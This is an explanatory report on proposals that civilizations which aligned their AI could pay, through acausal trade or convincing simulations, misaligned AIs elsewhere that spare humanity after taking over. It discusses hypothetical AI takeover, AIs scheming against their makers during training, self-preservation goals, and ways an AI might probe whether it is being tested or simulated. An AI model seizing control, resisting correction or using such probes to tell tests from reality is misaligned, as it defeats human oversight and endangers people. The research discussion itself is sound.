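# Paying misaligned AIs from worlds where alignment succeeded

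## The idea and the concepts it depends on

Several writers on AI safety have proposed a way for people to survive even if their attempts to control artificial intelligence fail. Humanity might one day build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that wants what its makers intended. These writers propose that humanity then spend a small share of its new wealth rewarding AIs that didn't want what their makers intended and seized control of their worlds, but let the inhabitants live. An AI that takes over in some other world, and can work out that such rewards exist, then has a selfish reason to leave the people around it alone. The two worlds exchange no messages, so each side acts on what it can predict about the other.

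The usual example of a misaligned AI is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that values only the number of paperclips in existence. Suppose one takes over Earth. It could dismantle the planet for material, but it leaves Earth to its inhabitants and uses the rest of the universe, giving up one planet's worth of paperclips. In another world, where people did build the AI they wanted, their descendants find that this paperclip maximizer spares its makers, and in return they devote ten planets to paperclips. If the two worlds count equally, the AI gains a net nine planets' worth of paperclips. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this trade. Matolcsi had found no earlier writing that set out the idea as a concrete proposal.

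An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what its makers wanted. This report concerns misaligned AIs that can also take control of their world. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a biographical chapter on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, credits him with the paperclip thought experiment, which starts with a system assigned to improve a factory's output. As a piece on Econlib, an economics website, explains, such an AI does not hate anyone; people are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive means making fewer. The loss is tiny compared with what it could make from a universe, but an AI that cares only about paperclips still needs a reason to accept it.

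### Branches and measure

"Another world" can mean a branch of history in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. In this interpretation, a process with several possible outcomes produces all of them, each in a branch that no longer interacts with the rest. Some people in this debate include a wider collection of worlds, up to every mathematically possible universe. Here, "branch" covers all of these and means one of the ways history goes. A branch is successful if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and failed if a misaligned AI takes over.

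Each branch has a measure, which is its weight when adding up outcomes across all branches, and these weights can differ. If the successful branches had a tenth of the measure of the failed ones, a payment of ten planets in the successful branches would only just make up for the loss of one planet in the failed ones.

Measure is easy to confuse with confidence. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, distinguished giving humanity a 20% chance of success from thinking that 20% of the branches starting from here succeed. A person might say 20% because they don't know whether alignment is easy or hard, while believing that nearly every branch goes the same way in either case. On that view, there is a large chance that almost no successful branches exist to pay anyone.

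### Acting on a prediction

A paperclip maximizer in a branch where alignment failed cannot cause anything to happen in a branch where it succeeded. Whether it has any reason to care what happens there depends on an old dispute in decision theory, which is usually introduced with Newcomb's problem.

A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take that box alone, and left the box empty if it expected the player to take both.

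Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal consequences. A player who follows it reasons that her choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If she gives probability *p* to the million being there, taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and taking one is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she does that. She nearly always goes home with $1,000, while players who take only the opaque box nearly always go home with a million.

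Suppose the predictor is right with probability *q*, and the player treats her own choice as evidence of what the predictor did. Taking one box then has an expected value of *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is better when *q* is above 50.05%, so the predictor only has to do slightly better than chance.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) generalizes this into the rule that you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. Taking one box was the better policy before the predictor acted, so a UDT player takes one box even after the contents are fixed. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that the one-boxer still gives up $1,000. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey, 31% of them favored taking both boxes, 21% favored one,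 and the rest gave some other answer.

The paperclip maximizer's position has the same structure. Let *f* be the measure of the failed branches in which it takes over, and *s* the measure of the successful branches that would give it ten planets in return for sparing Earth. A policy of sparing Earth loses it one planet in the failed branches and gains it ten in the successful ones, so the policy yields more paperclips overall whenever 10 × *s* is greater than *f*. A UDT agent adopts the policy for this reason and keeps to it after learning that it is in a failed branch. A CDT agent that is certain it is in a failed branch takes the planet, because it could use the planet and sparing it would have no effect elsewhere. The UDT calculation holds even if the successful branch is not real, as long as success was a live possibility from the standpoint at which the agent judges its policies.

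When both sides reason this way, the result is an acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other does. The successful civilization pays because it predicts that the AI spares people, and the AI spares them because it predicts the payment.

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares argues that agents of this kind are not inherently decent to one another. He wrote it after seeing a suggestion on Twitter that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. He writes of "logical decision theory", a family that includes UDT. In his opening parable, a second predictor, Omicron, fills both boxes regardless of what the player will do. The agent that everyone expected to take one box takes both, because it wants the money and this time its choice does not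 affect what is in the boxes.

The same goes for cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A paperclip maximizer will cooperate with an opponent that can predict it and will answer in kind, because that gets it more paperclips. It will defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock can't respond to what it does. It will defect for the same reason against people who build it by accident and then hope for the best.

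Soares allows one exception, and the proposal falls under it. If 10% of opponents are such rocks and the other 90% cooperate only with players who would also cooperate with a rock, the paperclip maximizer is kind to rocks, because its treatment of them decides how the others treat it. In the proposal, the people of the failed branch are the rock, and the successful branches are the opponents who care what happens to it. Soares doubts that the universe holds many minds who would punish the exploitation of the helpless on principle, and he adds that they could hardly make up for the loss of half a universe. But the people in his examples ask for half a universe, and the loss of one planet would take much less to make up for. The successful branches also have a more particular motive than principle, since the victims are their close kin.

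A bargain with an AI also requires that the other party's decision depend on what the AI would actually do later. Soares illustrates this with an AI in a locked box. Its keeper thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI, once free, would hand over half the universe. His expected share is a quarter of the universe, which is better than his other prospects, so he opens the box. This is not a trade, because an AI that intended to cheat would be released on the same guess and would keep everything. No human can read an alien mind well enough to meet the condition. This is a strong reason to look for the paying party in a branch where alignment succeeded, because a civilization with an aligned superintelligence has a fair chance of finding out how a given AI would behave.

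### Why there is something to trade

The trade works only if the two sides value additional planets differently. A paperclip maximizer has linear returns to resources, so the billionth planet yields as many paperclips as the first. Many people have diminishing returns. They care enormously about having one inhabited planet rather than none, but hardly at all about having a billion and one rather than a billion.

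Suppose the successful branches pay *k* planets for each Earth spared. The AI gains if *k* × *s* is greater than *f*. A human who also valued every planet alike would give up *k* × *s* and get back *f*, so she would gain only if *k* × *s* were less than *f*, and no value of *k* satisfies both conditions. But if she values a living Earth in the failed branch *V* times as much as a surplus planet in the successful one, she gains as long as *k* × *s* is less than *V* × *f*. If *s* and *f* are equal and *V* is one million, both sides gain at any *k* between one and a million, provided that the payment is small relative to the successful civilization's total holdings. Home insurance relies on the same asymmetry, because losing a house is a calamity for the owner but matters much less to the insurer she pays.

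The gains therefore come entirely from how humans value additional resources, and people who value them differently should decline. Matolcsi acknowledges that giving up ten planets to save one is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare in the universe as possible. He makes the offer because he does not want his friends and their children to die, and he thinks that people who feel the same way can give up planets from their own share of the future.

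### From deterrence to payment

The earliest version that Matolcsi could find dates from 2007, when Rolf Nelson posted it to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. Nelson imagined a rogue AI whose only goal was to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and which was about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. He suggested making a well-publicized promise beforehand. If a friendly AI came about instead, Nelson would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy up to the moment of decision. The friendly AI would cut the copy's power if it moved to destroy mankind, and let it finish the calculation if it relented. The original rogue AI, having read the promise on the internet, could not be sure that it was not the copy.

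Nelson worked on the idea on a blog that autumn. The last entry of the year, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), points to a forerunner. In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga had argued that a Dr. Evil in a similar predicament, unsure whether he is himself or a duplicate, ought to give in, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. An October draft on Nelson's blog already has a simple example with a successful and a failed branch. Alice can build a friendly AI, Bob would build a dangerous one by mistake, and a coin toss decides which of them gets to build. Alice announces that, if she wins, her AI will run Bob's AI on the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and will cut off its reward unless it treats people well. Bob's AI scores 1 if it really takes over and disregards everyone, 0.999 if it takes over and leaves people reasonable freedom, and 0 if it misbehaves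 under Alice's supervision. It cannot tell who won the toss. Good behavior scores 0.999 either way, while bad behavior has an expected score of 1 minus the probability that Alice won, so the AI behaves well if it thinks that probability is above one in a thousand.

Nelson thought the idea had a small chance of success but was worth trying given the stakes. He noted that the AI might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation, that its makers might have built in the axiom that it was not in one, or that it might have a standing goal of never yielding to manipulation. He also wanted to limit the promise to at most a hundred-thousandth of humanity's later resources.

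Bostrom discussed the same idea in a box in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, an installment of an online reading group on the book, summarizes it as an AI thinking it might be in a simulation and so trying to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Bostrom noted that the effect depends on what the AI wants. An AI with modest goals, such as creating forty-five virtual paperclips, could get everything it wants inside a simulation and might obey for that reason, even if it had the power to take over the real world. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might behave as if simulations did not exist, because it can accomplish so little in one. Nelson's rogue AI, with its single finite sum, had a modest goal. A later paper, *Message to Any Future AI*, has a section on "Rolf Nelson's attack" and addresses its argument directly to the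 AI.

Matolcsi adds a payment. His civilization also runs simulations, but it rewards a well-behaved AI with planets in the real universe, so even an insatiable paperclip maximizer has something to gain from being in a simulation. The civilization makes no threats, and an uncooperative AI gets, at best, a server to run on. He regards this and the acausal trade between branches as basically the same proposal, but finds the version with simulations easier to think about. Like *Message to Any Future AI*, his post is intended for a future AI. He wrote it mainly so that such an AI would find evidence that some people intend to pay.

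Soares had encountered the idea two years earlier, when a commenter under his post asked about neighboring branches where humanity succeeds. According to Matolcsi, Soares grudgingly agreed that it might work, but gave three reasons to doubt it. Successful branches may have very little measure. Survivors in those branches may be unable to work out which of the many possible AIs killed their counterparts, and therefore what to offer as payment. They may also prefer to spend the planets on themselves.

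## How the proposed deal works, step by step

The plan starts in a world where people have already built an aligned superintelligence and settled much of the reachable universe, which is all the matter and energy a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes that they then use a small fraction of that matter and energy as follows.

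1. They simulate a large number of societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are so convincing that a young AI, just smart enough to take over its world, can't tell them from reality.
2. In some of the simulations, a misaligned AI takes over.
3. The simulators watch how it treats the people there.
4. If it behaves as they want, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

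An AI that takes over a real world sees the same things as one that takes over in a simulation, so it has to decide how to treat people without knowing where it is. Matolcsi wants to protect the people in real worlds, where nobody is watching and nobody will step in.

If computer simulations aren't good enough, the simulators can set aside physical planets, wait for life to evolve there and build AI, and monitor it all with tiny robots while faking the stars in the sky. Matolcsi doubts they will need to. He would also prefer the people in the simulations to be unconscious, or played by willing actors from outside, because creating real people for this purpose raises ethical problems.

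### The approved behavior

An AI that has taken over must first stabilize the world and make sure nobody builds another dangerous AI, while otherwise leaving people unharmed. Then it rewrites its own code so that it can never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only as much as it must to stop humanity from wiping itself out with new technology. It has to do this before it becomes smart or well informed enough to expect to find out whether it is in a simulation.

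Because a promise is not enough, the simulators use their own superintelligence to check that the change binds the AI and any successors it builds. Making a binding change is hard for the AI, because it must work out how to set the goals of a more powerful mind, which its makers failed to do. Matolcsi lets it take as long as it needs. He thinks this adds little burden, since the AI would be wise to solve the problem anyway before building anything smarter than itself.

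Once the AI has bound itself, it is free to conquer the rest of the universe. As it spreads, it will become increasingly confident that it is in the real world, because simulators would be unlikely to create so much space. This won't affect the people on Earth, because the AI is already bound.

The AI has to bind itself to sparing people before it tests whether it is in a simulation, because an AI that could check first would never have to give anything up. Suppose the simulators paid every AI that ended up sparing people, regardless of when it decided to. A paperclip maximizer would leave everyone alone until it found out where it was. It would then bind itself and collect its ten planets if it was in a simulation, but dismantle the Earth if it was in the real world, so the simulators would gain nothing by paying. They therefore pay neither an AI that attacks people nor one that starts testing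 before it has bound itself.

Matolcsi gives several examples of forbidden tests. The AI may not build successors smart enough to see through the deception. It may not begin large-scale space colonization, which would force the simulators to model a much bigger world, or run computations chosen because simulating them would take a lot of computing power. Another forbidden test exploits the simulators' ethics. They would never knowingly create a being that could only be miserable, so an AI might try to make one and see whether anybody intervened. Matolcsi warns that the simulators would intervene and would count the attempt as a breach of the rules.

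The rule about order is for AIs that, unlike a UDT agent, would take the planet once they knew they were in the real world. Even a CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to bind itself while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation, because it will get ten planets if it is.

### What the simulators pay

Matolcsi lists what he would give an AI if he ran the simulations himself, as a hint to any AI that is trying to guess what its simulators want. An AI that left people alone would get ten planets. He would reduce this in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over, so an AI that killed a tenth of humanity would get nine. However many it killed, he would still give it two planets if it permanently left some human population alive and free.

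He would also pay two planets to an AI that found it necessary to kill everyone physically but scanned their brains and ran the copies in a virtual world, as long as the copies had experiences like the originals'. An AI could earn ten planets beyond the basic ten by improving life on Earth in ways that Matolcsi's future self approves of and the inhabitants don't really object to. His examples are ending animal suffering without inconveniencing humans much, and running a pleasant simulated afterlife for people who consent to it. The AI should be conservative about such improvements and largely defer to what people in 2024 would have approved of.

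Some AIs would want to use their planets in ways the simulators could not accept. All payments come with a ban on torturing sentient beings, and in harder cases Matolcsi would look for a substitute that the AI values as much. If an AI loved fox hunting, he might offer it thirty planets instead of ten on condition that it hunted robot foxes with no feelings.

He offers different terms to an AI with limited goals, such as surviving, protecting its reward signal, or finishing some large but bounded task. Such an AI has little use for a whole universe, so he asks more of it. If it builds a successor that is aligned with humanity, apart from a safeguard protecting the original AI, and hands over power, the simulators guarantee its survival or the completion of its task. If it only spares people, the simulators give it what it wants with a probability of 50%. If it needlessly harms people, that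 probability is at most 25%.

All of these payments go to AIs that take over, which gives an AI still in training a reason to try. Matolcsi therefore adds a rule for a highly capable AI that could have schemed against its makers but deliberately let them align it. The simulators save a copy of it from before training changed its values, revive that copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor. This could work for an AI that mainly wants to survive. A paperclip maximizer with a good chance of taking over is harder to persuade, because in the real world it would give up a whole universe of paperclips, not just one planet, and ten planets would be far too little in return.

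The reward for brain scans could also encourage an AI to kill people. Running the copies takes far less than a planet, so a paperclip maximizer could scan and kill everyone, use nearly all of the Earth, and still collect two planets if it was in a simulation. Leaving people alone would give it eight more planets in a simulation but one fewer in the real world, so it would do better by killing everyone unless it thought the chance of being in a simulation was above one in nine. Matolcsi offers the two planets only where the AI finds the killing necessary, and the simulators would have to enforce that condition strictly.

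### The AI's calculation

Let *p* be the probability that a paperclip maximizer gives to being in a simulation of this kind. If it spares people, it loses one planet in the real world, which has probability 1 − *p*, and gains ten in a simulation. Compared with taking everything, its expected gain in planets is

10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1.

This is positive when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The break-even point would be one in ten if the AI also counted the simulated Earth as a loss, but it would not have kept that planet anyway.

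| Probability of being in a simulation | Expected loss (planets) | Expected gain (planets) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | −0.9989 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 1 in 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 2 | +1.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | +4.5 |
| 2 in 3 | 0.33 | 6.67 | +6.33 |

The highest and lowest probabilities in the table come from the discussion under Matolcsi's post. He imagined that half of all civilizations succeed and that each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. Two simulated takeovers would then occur for every real one, so a young AI that knows nothing else should put its chance of being in a simulation at two in three. One commenter thought that the figure could be as low as 1 in 10,000, because there are so many possible misaligned AIs that the simulators could cover only a tiny fraction of them. At that probability, an offer of ten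 planets has an expected value of a thousandth of a planet, so the AI would take the Earth instead.

The AI must also believe that its simulators will pay. Another commenter suggested that the AI would put the chance at about one half, since it can't know whether people in the far future will keep to such a plan. The ten planets are then worth five on average, and the break-even point rises to one in six.

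Matolcsi made up the figure of ten planets for illustration. He expects the simulators to choose the payment and the number of simulations so that sparing people is clearly the better bet. Suppose only one civilization in a hundred succeeds, so that there are 99 real takeovers for each success. If every successful civilization runs ten simulations, an AI's chance of being in one is 10 in 109, just over the break-even point, and each civilization pays a hundred planets in total. A single simulation with a payment of a hundred planets also works, since the chance of being in it is 1 in 100 and the break-even point falls to 1 in 101. For a paperclip maximizer only the total payment matters, which is one reason Soares thinks the argument doesn't depend on the number of simulations.

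### The schemes Soares had already refuted

Matolcsi accepts most of Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, but he thinks its arguments defeat only proposals weaker than his own. Several of these also try to convince an AI that it may be in a simulation, and most of them ask it for half the universe.

The payment has to grow with the request. If an AI has a 10% chance of being in a simulation, it must be offered nine planets in exchange for one, or four and a half universes in exchange for half a universe, which is more than anyone has. Matolcsi agrees that the larger request is hopeless, so he asks for only one planet.

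Soares at first overlooked this when he commented on Matolcsi's post. He supposed that humanity survives in one branch in a billion and runs a trillion convincing simulations there, which makes the AI seem a thousand times more likely to be in a simulation than in the real world. He argued that the AI would still seize the universe in front of it, because that universe is worth more than everything the survivors own multiplied by the one-in-a-billion chance. After another commenter pointed out that Matolcsi wanted only one planet, Soares withdrew the objection and wrote that this "does change the calculus". By his numbers, the survivors would have to give up a little over a billion planets for each Earth.

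A second scheme in Soares's post would reward the AI out of what it hands over. People promise that if they get half the universe, they will use it to run many copies of the AI, and will give the copies 1% of the universe for its generosity. The AI then can't tell whether it is the original or one of the later copies. Soares points out that if it takes everything, people never get the resources to run any copies, and it ends up with one universe of paperclips. If it hands over half, it ends up with the other half plus the 1% reward, or 0.51. Increasing the reward can't make the scheme work, because people can never return more than they received. The objection does not apply to Matolcsi's plan, in which the reward comes from a branch where people solved alignment in the ordinary way, so they have the resources to give it regardless of what the AI in the failed branch does.

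Soares also considers simulations run by people today, who might train a young AI in a series of increasingly complex games so that it is never sure when it has reached the real world. He replies that the AI would know, because the real world contains vastly more computing power than any simulation we could build and is the first world that offers a convincing explanation of how the AI came to exist. The AI could make some superintelligent trades on the stock market and see whether the response looked like that of billions of human brains. It could also factor certain very large numbers, which would prove that it had access to a great deal of computing power. Matolcsi agrees but points out that this argument doesn't cover the simulations that a civilization spanning galaxies could run. He seems right about a young AI confined to one planet. Soares's point still largely holds for a more powerful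 AI, and Matolcsi's ban on testing is an attempt to get the AI's commitment before it becomes that powerful.

Soares also objects that people could not specify what they wanted in return. An English phrase such as "do what's good" has no exact counterpart in an alien mind, and an AI trained on human judgments might learn to produce what people label good, including things that only look good. People would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could state the request properly. Matolcsi answers that the AI only needs to predict what its simulators will reward, much as it predicted what its trainers would reward. He also asks only that people stay alive and free, which is a simpler request than an ideal future. The difference between being good and looking good also matters less, because the AI has to expect judges with a superintelligence of their own, who would be much harder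 to fool than its trainers were.

Soares's objection to threats carries over most clearly, though only for some AIs. He imagines an AI that cares about its own sensory rewards, and people who promise that if it refuses to share, they will create a huge number of copies of it and give them low rewards. An AI known to give in to such threats would attract more of them, so he expects it to ignore them. The promise could only have an effect if people would carry it out even when they knew it had failed, but people who make a threat because it might work are admitting that they wouldn't carry it out in that case.

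A paperclip maximizer has no such complaint about Matolcsi's plan, because without the simulations it would get nothing in the successful branches, and with them it has a chance of ten planets there. But in the comments under Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that the plan is still a threat to an AI that cares about its experiences averaged over all its copies. If nobody ran simulations, every copy would be in the real world and would have everything it wanted. The simulators create many more copies only to influence the AI's behavior, and those copies end up on a server if they refuse the deal.

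Matolcsi replied that he was talking about paperclip maximizers. His terms for AIs that want only to survive are more vulnerable to the objection, because a copy that refuses has at most a 25% chance of survival. He offers that chance partly so that the AI always gains from having existed, and partly so that the offer does not count as a threat. This works if the AI values each extra copy that has some chance of survival, but not if it cares about the proportion of its copies that survive.

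Soares also sees no particular reason to think that, if an AI is in a simulation, the simulators would reward it for kindness to humans. They might equally reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi considers this the closest thing in Soares's post to an argument against Matolcsi's plan. He answers that the descendants of a civilization like ours are the most likely to simulate Earth on the brink of superintelligence, and that those who aligned their AI have at least as good a reason to do so as the misaligned AIs that won elsewhere. He therefore thinks a simulated AI should consider friendly simulators at least as likely as humanity succeeding at alignment.

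## Which AIs would accept, and whether simulations are needed

If an AI takes friendly simulators seriously, how much it values their offer depends on what it wants. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible cares about the size of the payment, while one that wants only to stay alive cares about how likely it is to be in a simulation. Much of the argument in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* comes from this difference.

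### An AI that adds up outcomes across branches

Consider first a paperclip maximizer that weighs each outcome by the measure of the branch it happens in. Suppose each successful branch runs *N* simulations and pays *q* planets to every AI that spares people in one of them. As before, *s* is the measure of the successful branches and *f* the measure of the failed ones. An AI that can't tell simulated takeovers from real ones puts its chance of being in a simulation at

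*N* × *s* / (*N* × *s* + *f*).

If it spares people, it gains *q* planets with that probability and loses one planet with the remaining probability, *f* / (*N* × *s* + *f*). Both fractions have the same denominator, so the AI comes out ahead whenever

*N* × *q* × *s* > *f*.

Each successful branch pays a total of *N* × *q*. Doubling the number of simulations and halving each payment leaves that total unchanged. The AI becomes more confident that it is in a simulation, but what it should do stays the same.

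The two can differ greatly, as in Soares's example, where humanity survives in one branch in a billion and that branch contains a trillion simulations. The table compares this example with other cases in which humanity is equally unlikely to survive. In every row the AI gives up one planet in nearly all branches, so it should accept only if the weighted gain is above one.

| Simulations | Planets paid in each | Total paid | AI's chance of being in a simulation | Gain weighted by measure (planets) |
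|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in a billion | 0.00000001 |
| 1 trillion | one millionth | 1 million | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 1 trillion | one hundredth | 10 billion | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 1 in a billion | 10 |

In the second row, the AI is almost certain it is in a simulation but should still take the Earth, because the survivors' million planets exist in only a billionth of the branches. In the last row, it is almost certain it is in the real world but should still spare people.

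Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, agrees with Soares on this point, though he disagreed with him about how likely the deal is to work and agreed with most of Matolcsi's post. Greenblatt's condition is that the resources set aside for rescuing people, weighted by measure and summed across the multiverse, exceed the resources needed to keep those people alive. He adds that if the AI has roughly linear returns and follows UDT, or a decision theory that treats its own choice as evidence about other agents, nobody has to simulate it, and the payers only have to predict accurately what it will do.

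### What the simulations add

A CDT agent, by contrast, has a reason to spare people only while it is unsure whether it is in a simulation, but a single convincing simulation with a large enough payment would give it that reason.

Matolcsi accepts that the number of simulations makes no difference to an ideal agent, but he thinks the commenters are too confident that the first AI to take over will be an ideal agent. Many people ignore a chance of one in a billion however large the prize, and a young AI might do the same. Such an AI would turn down the single payment of ten billion planets in the last row of the table but accept the same total divided among a trillion simulations. Since running the simulations takes few resources compared with the payments, Matolcsi would rather make a million payments of ten planets than one payment of ten million, so that the offer also appeals to AIs with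 cruder reasoning.

But an AI this crude might also accept the second row, where it loses by its own standards. One commenter warned that anyone who fools young superintelligences should expect retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replied that he did not want to make an AI act against its own interests, and that the simulations were meant to help it notice a bargain that was already good for it. Soares was not persuaded, because a scheme that needs an AI to be irrational in one particular way requires people to build in that irrationality and make it last. He thinks they are no better at that than at building an aligned AI. His objection is decisive against a scheme that depends on the AI's mistake, but has much less force against adding simulations to a payment that is already large enough.

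Each simulation may create an AI to whom the simulators have moral obligations, and Greenblatt points out that predicting an AI's behavior without running it would avoid this. The people in a simulation could be unconscious or played by actors, but the simulators have to run the AI itself. If they refused on principle to create conscious AIs, a conscious AI that took over a real world could conclude that nobody was simulating it. Matolcsi doubts that prediction and simulation are so distinct, because he thinks it about 50% likely that finding out what such AIs value, and which of them spare people, requires some kind of simulation anyway.

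Soares also questioned the need for secrecy. The simulators could introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the rescued people a second, instead of hiding and then giving the AI two stars for setting one aside for its makers. Matolcsi granted much of this but would still run some hidden simulations, because an AI may eventually establish that no friendly buyers live within its reach, and it would then need another reason to have kept its makers alive.

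The number of simulations matters much more when an AI must pass them before it gets real power. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a paper from the Global Priorities Institute, models an AI that faces *N* simulated tasks and then a real one, and forgets each task before the next. In each task it can take the action its principal prefers or misbehave by taking the one it prefers itself. If the principal gives it the real task only after it has behaved well in every simulation, an AI that misbehaves with probability *d* in each task has a *d* × (1 − *d*)^*N* chance of reaching the real task and misbehaving there. The AI maximizes this chance by setting *d* to 1/(*N* + 1), which gives 25% with one simulation and less than 4% with nine. Matolcsi's simulations can't screen AIs in this way, because an AI that fails one loses its reward there, but its counterpart in a branch where alignment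 failed has already taken over.

Greenblatt raised a timing problem that most affects trades based on prediction. Sparing people hinders an AI most during the takeover and just afterwards, when it is in a hurry and not yet very intelligent. At that stage it may be unable to predict what a distant civilization would do. If so, the civilization would know that its decision to pay doesn't influence the AI's early choices, and would have no reason to pay for them. Greenblatt thinks a binding and well-specified commitment by humanity might be enough to fix this, if other branches or alien civilizations made similar ones. Simulations help a little, because an AI at that stage can suspect it is being tested without being able to model whoever runs the test in detail, but it still has to guess what they reward.

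### AIs that count their own experiences

Some AIs might care about what happens to them rather than what exists in the world, and give all their copies equal weight. The number of simulations then decides whether they accept. Soares's example has a thousand simulated copies for each real one. Suppose a copy scores 1 if it gets a life it likes and 0 if the simulators stop it, and that a real copy loses almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Sparing people then scores a total of about 1,001 for each real copy, compared with 1 for taking everything. The simulators could persuade this AI by offering it a trillion comfortable servers, which would be worthless to a paperclip maximizer.

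Soares's objection that this amounts to a threat is strongest if the AI cares about the average. In this example, an AI that refuses to cooperate averages about 0.001, compared with 1 if nobody ran simulations, so it does best if others know it would refuse. Greenblatt agreed that simulating such an AI could be a threat and preferred to set the case aside. He thought people could probably still reach a deal with AIs that are happy to be simulated as long as they get, say, a millionth of the universe.

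### AIs that want to survive or to finish one task

If an AI only wants to survive, the most anyone can offer it is certain survival. When a paperclip maximizer has only a small chance of being in a simulation, the simulators can make up for that by paying it more. With an AI that only wants to survive, they have to raise the chance by running more simulations.

Under Matolcsi's terms, an AI in a simulation raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points if it hands power to an aligned successor instead of only sparing people. If handing over power lowers its chance of survival by one point in the real world, it should do so when it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above about 2%. Sparing people instead of harming them raises its chance of survival by at least 25 points in a simulation. If doing so lowers that chance by only a tenth of a point in the real world, the AI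 should spare people when it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above about 0.4%. If humanity succeeded in one branch in a billion, reaching the 2% threshold would take roughly 20 million simulations in each successful branch.

An AI with a large but limited task is in a similar position, because it can't finish the task in a simulation that will soon end.

### AIs that ignore the argument

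An AI might refuse to give up a planet it can see for the sake of simulators it can't. Matolcsi regards this as one of the most serious objections. He guesses that a mind so closed to abstract argument would have trouble escaping its owners and taking over the world. But he points out that some people who are very skilled at politics and deception would never take an argument about simulations seriously, and nobody knows whether a powerful AI will resemble them.

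Two commenters thought that a competent AI ought to ignore the offer. One argued that people are confused about how to reason about simulations and copies of themselves, and assume that an AI will be too. On this view, the offer would only sway an AI whose makers had given it a flaw, and others could exploit that flaw too. The second commenter compared the offer to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of receiving it seems to justify paying. An AI that gave in to such offers would lose everything to the first person who made one, so it would never get as far as taking over.

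The comparison is weak when the AI has good reason to think it is probably in a simulation, and stronger when the case for accepting rests entirely on a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge payment. Either way, a defender can answer that accepting gets the AI more of what it wants on average. But an AI can fail to see that the deal is good for it and kill people anyway, which would be a mistake by its own standards.

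Another AI might take the argument seriously and use it to conclude that it is not in a simulation. Matolcsi imagines an AI that is in constant misery because most of the universe is not made of paperclips, yet wants to stay alive so that it can make more. Decent simulators would never create such a being, so it can infer that it is in the real world and will lose nothing by killing everyone. The simulators could prevent this inference only by creating miserable AIs on purpose. Matolcsi refuses to do that, and takes comfort in thinking that such an AI is unlikely to arise.

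### Goals that people could not bear to fund

A paperclip maximizer is easy to pay because paperclips are harmless. Matolcsi would be equally willing to fund an AI that wanted to fill space with rats on heroin. He worries more about an AI that has learned from human data and so has strong preferences about what happens to people or other sentient beings. Giving such an AI ten planets to use as it liked could result in an atrocity.

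Some of these AIs would want something from the particular people in front of them. The simulators couldn't give them this without taking away those people's freedom, and if the people turned out to be actors or unconscious, the AI might no longer care. An AI with a special attachment to the Earth would be just as hard to satisfy, since no number of distant planets would replace it. Matolcsi admits such a case would be difficult but expects it to be rare.

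The simulators would look for an acceptable substitute only after the AI had bound itself, so it has to trust them more than a paperclip maximizer does. But they also have more reason to be generous. If an AI would fill its universe with something terrible, even people who care only about total welfare would gain from stopping it. Matolcsi suggests giving such an AI a great deal in return for a binding promise never to do the worst of what it intended. No compromise would be possible with some AIs, which would expect nothing from cooperating and would destroy the Earth.

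### The AI can run simulations too

A misaligned AI that takes over its universe could also simulate societies on the verge of building AI. A commenter under Matolcsi's post imagined it doing this to reassure its younger self, by running simulations in which the young AI takes everything and nobody intervenes. A young AI that expects such simulations has less reason to assume that its simulators side with humanity.

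The AI would also be able to run more simulations than humanity. Suppose humanity wins in one branch in a thousand and runs a million simulations there, an average of 1,000 per branch across all branches. The AI wins in nearly all the others, so it can match humanity's total by running about 1,000 simulations in each branch it wins. If it runs 100,000 in each, its younger self can be 99% confident that any simulation it finds itself in is one the AI runs. The AI's simulations could also be short and crude, since they only have to convince a young AI.

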